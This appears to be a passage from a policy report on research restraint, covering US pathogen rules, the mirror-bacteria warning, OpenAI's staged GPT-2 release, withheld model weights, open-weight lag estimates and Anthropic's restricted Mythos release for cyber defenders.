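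Tuberculosis is the critics' best example. It spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics, so scientists do not usually expect it to cause an explosive epidemic. Yet it accounted for about half of the 40 projects still on hold in September 2026, according to a *Science* report that Huxiu published in translation as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Other suspended projects studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly.

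Some strains of tuberculosis resist the usual drugs, and defenders of the ban can argue that no laboratory should create another. That concern would justify checking the tuberculosis projects one by one, but it hardly explains why the ban included the antibody studies.

Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the new policy is intended to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. She also objects that scientists often cannot predict an experiment's results, which is why they run it. The government tried to address this by excluding from its definition results that experts would consider possible but highly unlikely, and by asking reviewers to weigh any contribution to medicines and vaccines. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, defended the independent review body by saying that funding agencies would no longer be assessing their own work.

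Lipsitch has wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, but even he has doubts about the wording. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying that the possible ways of applying it "range from too permissive to too restrictive." The 2014 pause had a similar problem on a smaller scale, since the NIH exempted so many of the projects it had first covered. But those exemptions came fairly quickly, while in 2026 researchers were still waiting because the body that could clear them had not started work.

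### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. All known organisms build their proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA from "right-handed" units. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. It could not evolve from existing life, so it would exist only if people made it.

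A few scientists had hoped to make mirror bacteria, partly out of curiosity and partly because mirror molecules last longer in the body and might make good drugs. In December 2024 some of them joined a group of 38 authors who argued in *Science* that nobody should make them. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that most of them had been sceptical of the danger at first but became deeply concerned after examining it in detail.

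The group argued that a mirror bacterium might escape the immune defences of humans, other animals and plants, because those defences recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and other predators that normally limit bacteria would probably have trouble attacking it too. If it could also find enough food outside the laboratory, which the group considered plausible, it might spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of species. The group said only that it could not rule this out, and that even a much less capable mirror bacterium could do irreversible harm.

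Safer designs did not reassure them. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium dependent on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but someone else could then remove that safeguard fairly easily. This makes mirror bacteria a harder problem than the one at Asilomar, where weakened bacteria were a large part of the solution.

The group recommended that nobody permit or fund research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that governments also prevent the production of certain components, such as a complete mirror genome. It wanted no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules for medicine, and thought most research on synthetic cells should continue.

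Kate Adamala, one of the lead authors, had worked toward creating mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. In 2025, two of her co-authors wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had halted. Their claim is credible because the field was small and they knew the people in it, though they have an interest in saying so and could not know about secret work.

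Mirror-bacteria researchers also gave up little by stopping. "Confronting risks of mirror life" estimated that the bacteria were at least a decade away, and scientists could still pursue most of the discoveries and products that might come from work leading up to them. Fouchier and Kawaoka, by contrast, had to put aside flu experiments that were ready to run.

### What funders and governments have done

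At the Asilomar anniversary meeting in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal not to create mirror life unless future research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. Conferences followed in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, and the US National Academies began an independent study. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

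Funders have moved more slowly. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, simply added mirror biology to its guidance on research that others might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the magazine he was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed the warning. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) was still proposing an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders as a step toward regulation. In February 2026, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2026) warned in a set of questions and answers that mirror genomes and other enabling technologies could be key precursors to mirror life.

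A footnote in the US government's July 2026 policy counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which bars federal funding for it. This is the strongest measure so far, and no government had passed a law against the work itself by September, according to Huxiu.

The scientists who signed the 2024 warning therefore seem to have had some influence on what the US government will fund. The officials who wrote the policy did not credit them, but the timing fits, and earlier rules had hardly mentioned mirror bacteria as a danger. Nobody has built a mirror bacterium, and nobody could have done so by now even without the warning. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts the technology ten to thirty years away. Until it is within reach, the absence of mirror life is not evidence that restraint works.

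Acting this early on mirror life still has an advantage over the flu pauses. In 2012 the viruses and the manuscripts already existed. In 2014 the government interrupted particular projects in a field with established methods, so it could achieve at most delay and better precautions. Mirror life research has no working method to leak, no finished result to publish and no laboratory with years of funding at stake, so a refusal now might still prevent anyone from building it.

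### Who disagrees

Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image molecules, told MIT Technology Review that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026), he and others argue against a broad moratorium on early-stage research. Adamala answers that no unpredictable breakthrough is needed, and that she could list the steps. Both may be right, since mirror organisms could be very far off even if reaching them takes only money and effort.

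Alexander Titus, who writes on biotechnology policy, objects to the habit of planning for the worst case. According to the essay *Mirror Life*, he argues that fears about recombinant DNA, genetically modified crops and synthetic cells each led to calls for bans, that the disasters never came, and that the policies stayed in place after the fears faded. Recombinant DNA is a weak example, since the NIH loosened its rules as evidence came in. The suspended tuberculosis grants support his view better. But false alarms about organisms made of ordinary molecules provide little evidence about the risk from mirror bacteria, which most immune systems might fail to detect.

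Professionals who might do or regulate the research are divided as well. In a survey described in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*, 27 percent wanted to prohibit research explicitly aimed at mirror organisms at this stage, 31 percent opposed a ban and 42 percent were unsure. Four in five still thought governments should already be considering regulation.

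Hardly anyone defends making a mirror bacterium. John Glass, a synthetic biologist and co-author of the 2024 warning, has said that pretty much everyone agrees it is a very bad idea (Ireland 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). The dispute is over how far short of a whole organism the work should stop. Zhu makes the kind of molecules that the warning would leave unrestricted, but longer molecules and more complete sets of them would bring a mirror cell closer. Two writers in Think Global Health expected some limits on complete mirror genomes and proteomes (full sets of an organism's proteins), but admitted that it was unclear what the rules should be or how anyone would enforce them.

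## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

Like the flu researchers, OpenAI had already finished the work when the argument over publication began. In February 2019 OpenAI, then a small laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually convincing text, but refused to release the full version.

### What OpenAI built and what it feared

GPT-2 is a language model, which continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word and adding it. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, collected from links that Reddit users had voted up. The full version has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. It could translate and answer questions a little, although OpenAI hadn't trained it specifically to do either.

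GPT-2 was unreliable. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. About half the attempts were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, but the model could do badly on technical ones. It sometimes described fires burning under water.

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam or abusive posts. People could already do all of this by hand, but a good language model would make it much cheaper. OpenAI also found that after some extra training on Amazon reviews, GPT-2 could write new reviews with a chosen star rating.

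On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-2's method and released the smallest version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many groups could do so at first and to give everyone time to discuss the consequences.

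In its February announcement, OpenAI promised another public discussion in six months but did not promise any further releases. It adopted the plan it called "staged release" in May, when it put out the second version.

| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions and a simple detector |
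| August | 774 million | A report on the model's effects and a template for sharing agreements |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so older accounts use those numbers.

### What happened between the stages

OpenAI gave four research groups early access to the larger versions. The contract required them to report every four weeks and to submit papers for review 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could block a paper only on safety grounds. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what these groups and OpenAI's own staff found.

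Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In their first study, a person picked the better samples, as a real propagandist might. OpenAI reported in August that 72 percent of one group of readers judged the stories credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles.

For a second study, they took out the human editor. The three larger versions each wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of a *Times* article about a North Korean cargo ship, and 200 people per version each read one story and rated its credibility out of ten. The 355-million version averaged 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The gap between the last two was not statistically significant. OpenAI took this as a reason to release the full model, because the 774-million version was already public and the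 full one seemed to add little. That reasoning is sensible, but it rests on variations of one news story. The full model's best stories may also have been better, which matters to someone who can throw the bad ones away. Nineteen readers gave the full model a perfect score and 14 gave the 774-million version one, though a difference that small could easily be chance.

The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism produced more worrying results. Its researchers fine-tuned (further trained) four copies of GPT-2, one each on writings by white supremacists, jihadists, Marxist-Leninists and anarchists. Each copy mostly kept to its ideology, though the white supremacist one, for example, once attacked Christianity for several lines before going back to attacking Islam. Fine-tuning also made the text much harder for an existing detector to recognise. The researchers needed the model's weights (its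 trained parameters) to fine-tune it, and an extremist group would need them too.

OpenAI's own staff worked on detecting GPT-2's output, and their best detector was right about 95 percent of the time on text from the full model. OpenAI thought a working system might need 99.9 percent or more. People write most online posts, so even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts. Text from larger models was also harder to detect. Under the same settings, a simpler detector was right 88 percent of the time on text from the smallest version and 74 percent on text from the largest.

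OpenAI also watched forums where people organise harassment and disinformation. Some people there, mostly people who understood little about the technology, discussed misusing GPT-2 after the February announcement, but the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage had prompted it, which suggests that the public warning drew some of the attention OpenAI was worried about. They found nobody writing code for misuse, but said they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

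This monitoring could not show whether the full model was safe to release, because only smaller versions were public for the first six months. The best test was unplanned and came in August, when two students released a full-sized copy.

### The replications

By late August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and knew of no public release at full size. In June Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had announced that he had rebuilt the full model and would release it on 1 July. He had spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on the project, using free computing time from a Google programme for researchers. He published a long defence of his plan and asked readers to change his mind.

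Three people from OpenAI talked with Leahy for about an hour. He came away grateful and better informed but not convinced. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety. Leahy stood by most of what he had said about GPT-2, but he now thought that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed a habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before then.

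Leahy's copy was also much weaker than the original. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it had a perplexity of 109, compared with 8.6 for OpenAI's model (lower perplexity means better prediction). Leahy doubted that his copy wrote any better than the smallest version of GPT-2, which anyone could already download, and called his decision not to release it mostly symbolic. But he thought the faults were easy to fix, so he may have given up a chance to release a good copy within weeks.

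Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, released a replica of GPT-2 called OpenGPT-2 on 22 August, just after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version. They rebuilt the dataset from Reddit links and adapted published code from Grover, a model that the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had made to generate and detect fake news. Google provided the computing for training, worth about $50,000, for free. OpenGPT-2 matched the original fairly closely on most tests.

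In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that an overwhelming number of people could replicate GPT-2. That is a bit strong, since most people cannot get $50,000 of free computing, but their replication did show that expertise was not much of a barrier. They also said they had tried several times to ask OpenAI about technical details, without success. OpenAI, for its part, reported that it was largely unable to find out how other groups' replications were going.

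### How long the model stayed out of reach

The delay is easier to estimate here than in most cases, because OpenAI had a clear alternative. Jack Clark, its policy director at the time, recalls that the standard process was to publish the paper, the code and the model. If OpenAI had followed that process, the full model would have come out with the announcement on 14 February. OpenGPT-2 came out 189 days after that date, and OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November, after 264 days.

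The public therefore waited about six months for a model of this quality, and OpenAI withheld very little during the last 75 days. By then other groups had released larger models. OpenAI finished the process anyway to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

Leahy may have been responsible for some of the 189 days. If he had fixed his model and released it on 1 July as planned, the public would have had a copy after 137 days. His restraint therefore delayed a public copy by at most 52 days, and may not have delayed it at all.

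Since 2019 it has become far cheaper to train a model like GPT-2. OpenAI used 32 of Google's specialised chips for a week, which cost about $43,000 at the prices of the time. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who used to work at OpenAI, could train a model that scored slightly higher on a set of 22 tests in about three hours for $73, according to figures that Willison (2026) reproduced. That is roughly 600 times cheaper over seven years, or 2.5 times cheaper each year:

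cost after t years = original cost ÷ 2.5^t

At this rate, a model that cost $43,000 to train would cost less than $1,000 after about four years and less than $100 after about seven. If the same rate held for a model that cost $100 million, training it would cost $100,000 after about seven and a half years.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied a public contest to train the smallest version of GPT-2 as fast as possible. The record fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in under two years. This speed-up may not hold for large models, because METR warns that training at this size probably differs greatly from training models with more than 100 billion parameters. Karpathy could also draw on years of shared code and better data that nobody had in 2019.

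Clark (2024) concluded in *Import AI 375*, from similar figures, that nobody can control a technology that gets over a hundred times cheaper in five years. That seems right for a permanent ban, but OpenAI was trying to delay replication by months. Falling costs mainly determine how many people can rebuild a model. The first replication can come well before costs fall, once one group has the money and wants to do it. In 2019 that took six months, with a published method and free computing from Google. A laboratory that also kept its method secret could expect a longer delay.

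### Was it a useful rehearsal or a publicity stunt?

Many researchers were annoyed from the start. Packt Hub collected their tweets, including one in which Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and thwarting reproducibility. Mark Riedl wrote that withholding the model made it look more important than it was and let OpenAI talk about saving the world. An open letter in the online magazine The Gradient asked OpenAI to publish the model. A reply there, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, defended withholding it, arguing that researchers have to consider how others might misuse their models.

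OpenAI may well have both wanted the attention and been sincere about the risk. The suspicion that it was seeking publicity was understandable, since it had demonstrated the full model to selected news outlets while most researchers got only the smallest one. But it kept working on the release for nine months after the headlines, negotiating contracts with universities and publishing the results, which a publicity stunt would not have required.

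Defenders of the staged release mostly valued it as practice for later decisions. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and nonprofits that includes OpenAI, called it "a useful experiment" in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it achieved little for GPT-2, which was easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. Clark said the field would need historical examples of how to handle dangerous research, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed.

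Cohen told the magazine that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for detecting their own output. The Grover team had found something similar. But OpenAI got better results from a detector built on RoBERTa, which does not generate text, than from one built on GPT-2 at the same size. It had also published large samples of the full model's writing in May, so outsiders could train detectors without the model. Without the weights, though, they could not study text from fine-tuned versions, which detectors struggled to identify. Only OpenAI's partners could do that with the full model before August. Withholding the model probably slowed some defensive research, though less than Cohen suggested.

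### Who gains from publication

Both sides drew comparisons with computer security. OpenAI described its plan as "responsible disclosure", a term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Gokaslan used the same comparison against OpenAI, pointing out that such delays often last only about a month. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that the analogy is misleading and propose a way to judge whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders.

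For attackers they ask two main things:

- **Counterfactual possession.** Would the attackers get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from each other?
- **Absorption and application capacity.** Could they understand the research and put it to use?

Publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but could not have found it themselves. What a laboratory publishes affects who is in this zone. A paper helps experts who had not thought of the idea, while a trained model helps people who cannot afford to train one.

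The same two questions apply to defenders, but it also matters how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to spread. Software flaws favor defenders on all of these points. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and computers install it automatically. Nuclear engineering is at the other extreme, since knowing how to build a centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

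Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse is often harder to defend against than a software flaw because it exploits ordinary social life. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no patch can stop people trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They consider only the security effects, so the other benefits of open science could still justify publication.

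Withholding GPT-2's weights could stop only people who were able to use them but unable to train a similar model, and that group seems to have been small. A government that wanted such a model could probably have trained its own. The people OpenAI saw on forums would have struggled to use the weights even if they had them. That leaves spammers and propagandists with a few programmers but little money. Solaiman and colleagues likewise expected the staged release to affect mainly attackers with low or middling resources. According to Clark, the misuses OpenAI had predicted became common only after very simple interfaces such as ChatGPT appeared.

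Facebook's researchers were already using their own models to build detectors for generated text, so their defensive work did not depend on OpenAI. Security researchers who delay publishing a flaw know the delay should end when a patch is ready. But nobody found a fix for GPT-2's misuse that platforms could simply install, so OpenAI had no obvious time to end its own delay.

Shevlane and Dafoe also think that researchers should ignore the chance that another group will soon publish the same result, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice if other people might follow the example, because otherwise each laboratory can cite the others as its excuse. Leahy ended up with much the same view. But the advice is about how to decide, and any assessment of what OpenAI's decision achieved has to take OpenGPT-2 into account.

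### Did the caution work, or was it unnecessary?

OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019. That could mean that the caution worked, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. If withholding the full model had been preventing serious harm, that harm should have appeared once anyone could download the model.

OpenGPT-2 apparently did no significant harm. It was public for 75 days before OpenAI released its own version, and OpenAI's monitoring found no significant misuse in that time. Five years later, Clark wrote that all the predicted misuses had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and that they had so far mattered less than he expected. Some harm may have gone unnoticed, particularly harm by governments, but more likely GPT-2 was too weak and too awkward to be worth misusing on a large scale.

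Nobody could be sure of this in February 2019, so it does not make the decision a mistake. The precaution also did fairly little harm. Outsiders went about six months without the best version, and OpenAI spent some staff time and lost a good deal of goodwill. Clark's own criticism is that OpenAI should have done more experiments before making its claims. For instance, it had not tested whether GPT-2 could impersonate people online.

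OpenAI and a former employee later disagreed publicly about what the episode meant. OpenAI's 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* described the company's treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and linked it to an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap. The company said it now preferred iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and learning from how people use them. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, replied that none of the caution depended on that belief. He said that OpenAI was already practising iterative deployment when it released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He worried that the company now wanted overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would hold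 anything back.

Brundage is right about the method, at least from May onwards. The 2019 documents cover spam, fake news and publication norms, and nothing in them suggests that the plan relied on a sudden leap. But OpenAI is probably right that it was more cautious with GPT-2 than it needed to be.

### What changed

The public got the full version of GPT-2 later than it otherwise would have, and someone other than OpenAI supplied it first. OpenAI eventually released the same model it had announced in February, with a detector and notes on its biases added. There is no sign that the staged release delayed large language models in general. By August, Nvidia had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, while OpenAI was still holding back its model with 1.5 billion.

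OpenAI influenced how a few other groups released their models that year. It said in August that Hugging Face, a company that builds language software, and the Grover team had explicitly adopted similar approaches. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released its text generator only in a version no larger than the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. These effects were mostly short-lived. The Grover team, for example, released its largest model within months, arguing that defenders needed it.

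Clark suspects that fewer people would have replicated GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it, because some built their versions to prove OpenAI wrong. The title of the Brown students' post, "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", supports his view, though others would have wanted a large public model anyway.

Later writers treated staged release as an established option and traced it to GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, recommended outside audits during staged releases and suggested that a neutral board should choose who got early access. Such a board would have addressed a fair complaint about OpenAI's partnerships, which was that OpenAI chose the people who studied it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) lists staged release among the standard methods, with GPT-2 as the first example. Its author, Irene Solaiman, had led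 OpenAI's 2019 report, so the paper is not independent evidence of the GPT-2 release's influence.

It also describes a case in which staged release failed badly. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

The staged release's effect on OpenAI's own later practice is harder to establish. The company later kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access to the model, which gave it revenue as well as control over misuse. Brundage's account is evidence of some continuity in how the staff thought about releases, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would have published GPT-3's weights if it had never held back GPT-2.

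## Models and methods withheld since GPT-2

In May 2020 OpenAI published a long paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, but it has never released the model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. From June, approved customers could send text to OpenAI's computers through an API and get a continuation back, but they could not download the model's weights. Other leading laboratories adopted the same arrangement, and several also began to keep their methods secret.

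### Danger or competition?

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of publishing it. The income would pay for research, the model was too big for most people to run, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it. All three were true, so the list doesn't show which mattered most.

OpenAI's actions are more informative, and they suggest that it had both safety and commercial motives. It reviewed customers' applications before they went live and kept a waiting list until November 2021, which lost it business and makes little sense unless it was worried about misuse. But in September 2020 it also gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, which it didn't need to do to control misuse.

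As the GPT-2 debate had shown, releasing weights helps people who cannot afford to train a model, while publishing a design mainly helps those who can, most of whom are competitors. OpenAI had described GPT-3's design in detail, but when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. He had every incentive to stress safety, so his statement is strong evidence of OpenAI's motive.

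OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent months testing and adjusting it before release. That delay was a sacrifice for safety because it cost OpenAI sales, whereas keeping the model's design secret probably protected them.

A reasonable safety argument for withholding a design is that publishing it lets more companies join a race that is already moving too fast. But a company would also withhold the design for profit, so outsiders can't check whether the safety argument affected the decision.

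In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scores 141 on the capability index kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The first version of GPT-4 scores 126, so the risk of misuse can hardly explain why its weights are still private. OpenAI may want to protect trade secrets, or may see no benefit in publishing an obsolete model.

Google DeepMind's restrictions look more plainly commercial. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, from interviews with current and former researchers, that DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and now held "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months. One researcher could not imagine it publishing the transformer paper today. That paper, published by Google researchers in 2017, described the design behind nearly all language models, including OpenAI's GPT series. Staff also told the newspaper that DeepMind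 had blocked a paper because it made Google's Gemini look worse than a rival. A person close to the company denied that it suppressed work on security flaws, and said it gave the affected firms time to fix them before it published.

A six-month embargo could improve safety if someone used the time to prepare a defence. Nothing in the newspaper's account suggests that anyone at DeepMind was doing so, and publishing an unflattering comparison with a competitor does not endanger the public.

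Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, attributed the general trend to "competitive concerns and worries about model misuse". They thought publishing software had mostly done good, but argued that AI models were different because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot make them install a safer version. They recommended that developers release some future models in stages or only through controlled access. Their argument is sound for withholding the weights of a dangerous model, but it gives much less support to keeping unflattering results secret.

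### The people who published anyway

Other groups responded to GPT-3, as they had to GPT-2, by building and releasing their own models. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to reproduce GPT-3, released a model with 20 billion parameters in February 2022. It had copied many of its training settings from OpenAI's paper because it couldn't afford to search for better ones. In May Meta offered researchers a 175-billion-parameter model called OPT, arguing that restricted access was holding back work on bias and toxicity. In July BigScience, an international collaboration, released BLOOM, a model of similar size that anyone could download.

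The public waited a little over two years for a freely downloadable model on the scale of GPT-3, compared with six months for GPT-2. Cost probably explains most of the difference. Two students with free computing time could rebuild GPT-2, but rebuilding GPT-3 took the resources of a large company or a publicly funded supercomputer. Companies that only wanted to buy access had a shorter wait, since AI21 Labs was selling access to a model that size by August 2021.

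Meta's next attempt at controlled access failed within days. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of models that researchers could apply to download for non-commercial work. Meta gave the files to many people, any of whom could share a copy, and about a week after the announcement somebody posted the weights online. By mid-March, researchers at Stanford had turned the smallest version into a passable chatbot for less than $600. In July Meta released the successor, Llama 2, openly.

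Companies that sell access through an interface don't have this weakness. Their customers never receive the model's weights, so anyone who wants a free equivalent has to build one.

### How far behind the open models are

The newest estimate of how long open models take to match closed ones is dated 3 December 2026. For each open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on an index of many tests and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 4 November with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. Among older models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release and DeepSeek-R1 was 130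 days behind.

A lag measured on release day is the smallest it will ever be. It then grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi's 64 days had become 93 by 3 December. If new open leaders appear at regular intervals, the average over time is roughly

average lag = lag at release + half the interval between open releases

With a lag of 64 days at release and a new leader every 60 days, for example, the average would be 94 days.

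This helps explain why Epoch AI gets a longer figure. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average gap was four months. Epoch AI used a lenient test, counting an open model as caught up if it beat the older closed one in at least 5 percent of simulated re-runs of the scores. When it required a strictly higher score, the gap rose to six months.

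Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar answer by another route. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has a stake in the result, but its arithmetic is easy to follow. It compared the length of tasks that models can complete, measured in human working time, and found closed models ahead by a factor of 1.74. The length closed models can handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so

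lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio) = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Hacking ability matters more than general ability for judging restraint, because it is what developers now most often withhold. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the strongest open model for hacking in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it matched a closed model released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, including a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. The gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also put GLM-5.2 four months behind on hacking, though about six months behind overall.

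By October Z.ai had a better model, GLM-5.3, but the measured gap with closed models was no smaller. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Different tests may explain why the gap was no smaller, or closed models may have jumped ahead in the spring. The estimates differ too much to show whether the gap is closing.

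For a developer at the frontier, keeping the weights private therefore delays a free equivalent by roughly two to six months in general ability and four to seven in hacking. The true delays may be somewhat longer, because laboratories often finish a model well before they sell it and never sell some of their best ones. Epoch AI adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their makers tune them to the public ones. Competitors can also train on the answers of a model that is on sale, a practice called distillation, so they might need longer to match a model they couldn't query.

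These figures assume that the developer sells access but keeps the weights private. A company that refuses to sell access has to consider other closed laboratories, which are usually much closer behind than open ones.

### Mythos and the head start for defenders

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it first to organisations that could fix them. Anthropic called the scheme Project Glasswing and said it aimed to give defenders "a head start". Eleven outside partners joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access.

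The dates below come from Anthropic's notices, except that the date of Fable 5's public release comes from Raschka and the date of the government's order comes from an October article in Lawfare.

| 2026 | Who could use the models | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations | Anthropic |
| About 9 June | Vetted partners get Mythos 5, and the public gets Fable 5, which has extra safeguards | Anthropic |
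| 12 June | Nobody: Anthropic has to withdraw both | US Commerce Department |
| 1 July | Access resumes | US government, by lifting its controls |
| November | Vetted defenders and life scientists get Mythos 5.2, and the public gets Fable 5.2 | Anthropic |

The Commerce Department caused the 19-day gap in June by using export controls to force the withdrawal of Mythos 5, so those days should not count as time that Anthropic gained by withholding the model. Anthropic apologised to customers and said it was trying to restore access. The order cut off defenders along with everyone else. When the controls ended, Anthropic initially announced the return of Mythos 5 only for a set of American organisations, although Glasswing had partners in more than fifteen countries.

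Under Anthropic's own restriction, the public waited about two months for a model of roughly the same general ability as the restricted one. After eight months, people still cannot freely buy the full hacking and biology skills, though security teams can now apply for them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, differing only where Fable's safeguards take effect. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3.

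This narrowness is decent evidence of a safety motive. Anthropic sold nearly all of the model's capabilities that were safe to sell and withheld those that seemed most dangerous. It also gave early access to its competitors Google and Microsoft, though both have also invested in it. Calling a model "too dangerous to release" was no doubt excellent advertising too, as people said of GPT-2, but a much shorter delay would have advertised the model just as well.

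Defenders used the time to look for flaws. By 2 June the first partners had found more than 10,000 that they rated as high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), an average of about 200 per organisation in two months. The total is Anthropic's own figure and counts all the flaws found, whether or not they were repaired.

A head start can be wasted if repairs reach users too slowly. When programmers fix a flaw in open-source software, they usually publish the new code before most users receive the update, and an attacker can study the change to find out what was wrong. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test on the Firefox web browser in which GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks on six releases before the updates had shipped, at roughly $1,000 each. So a partner that finds a thousand flaws also has to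 get a thousand repairs onto people's machines quickly, and many hospitals and small firms are slow to update.

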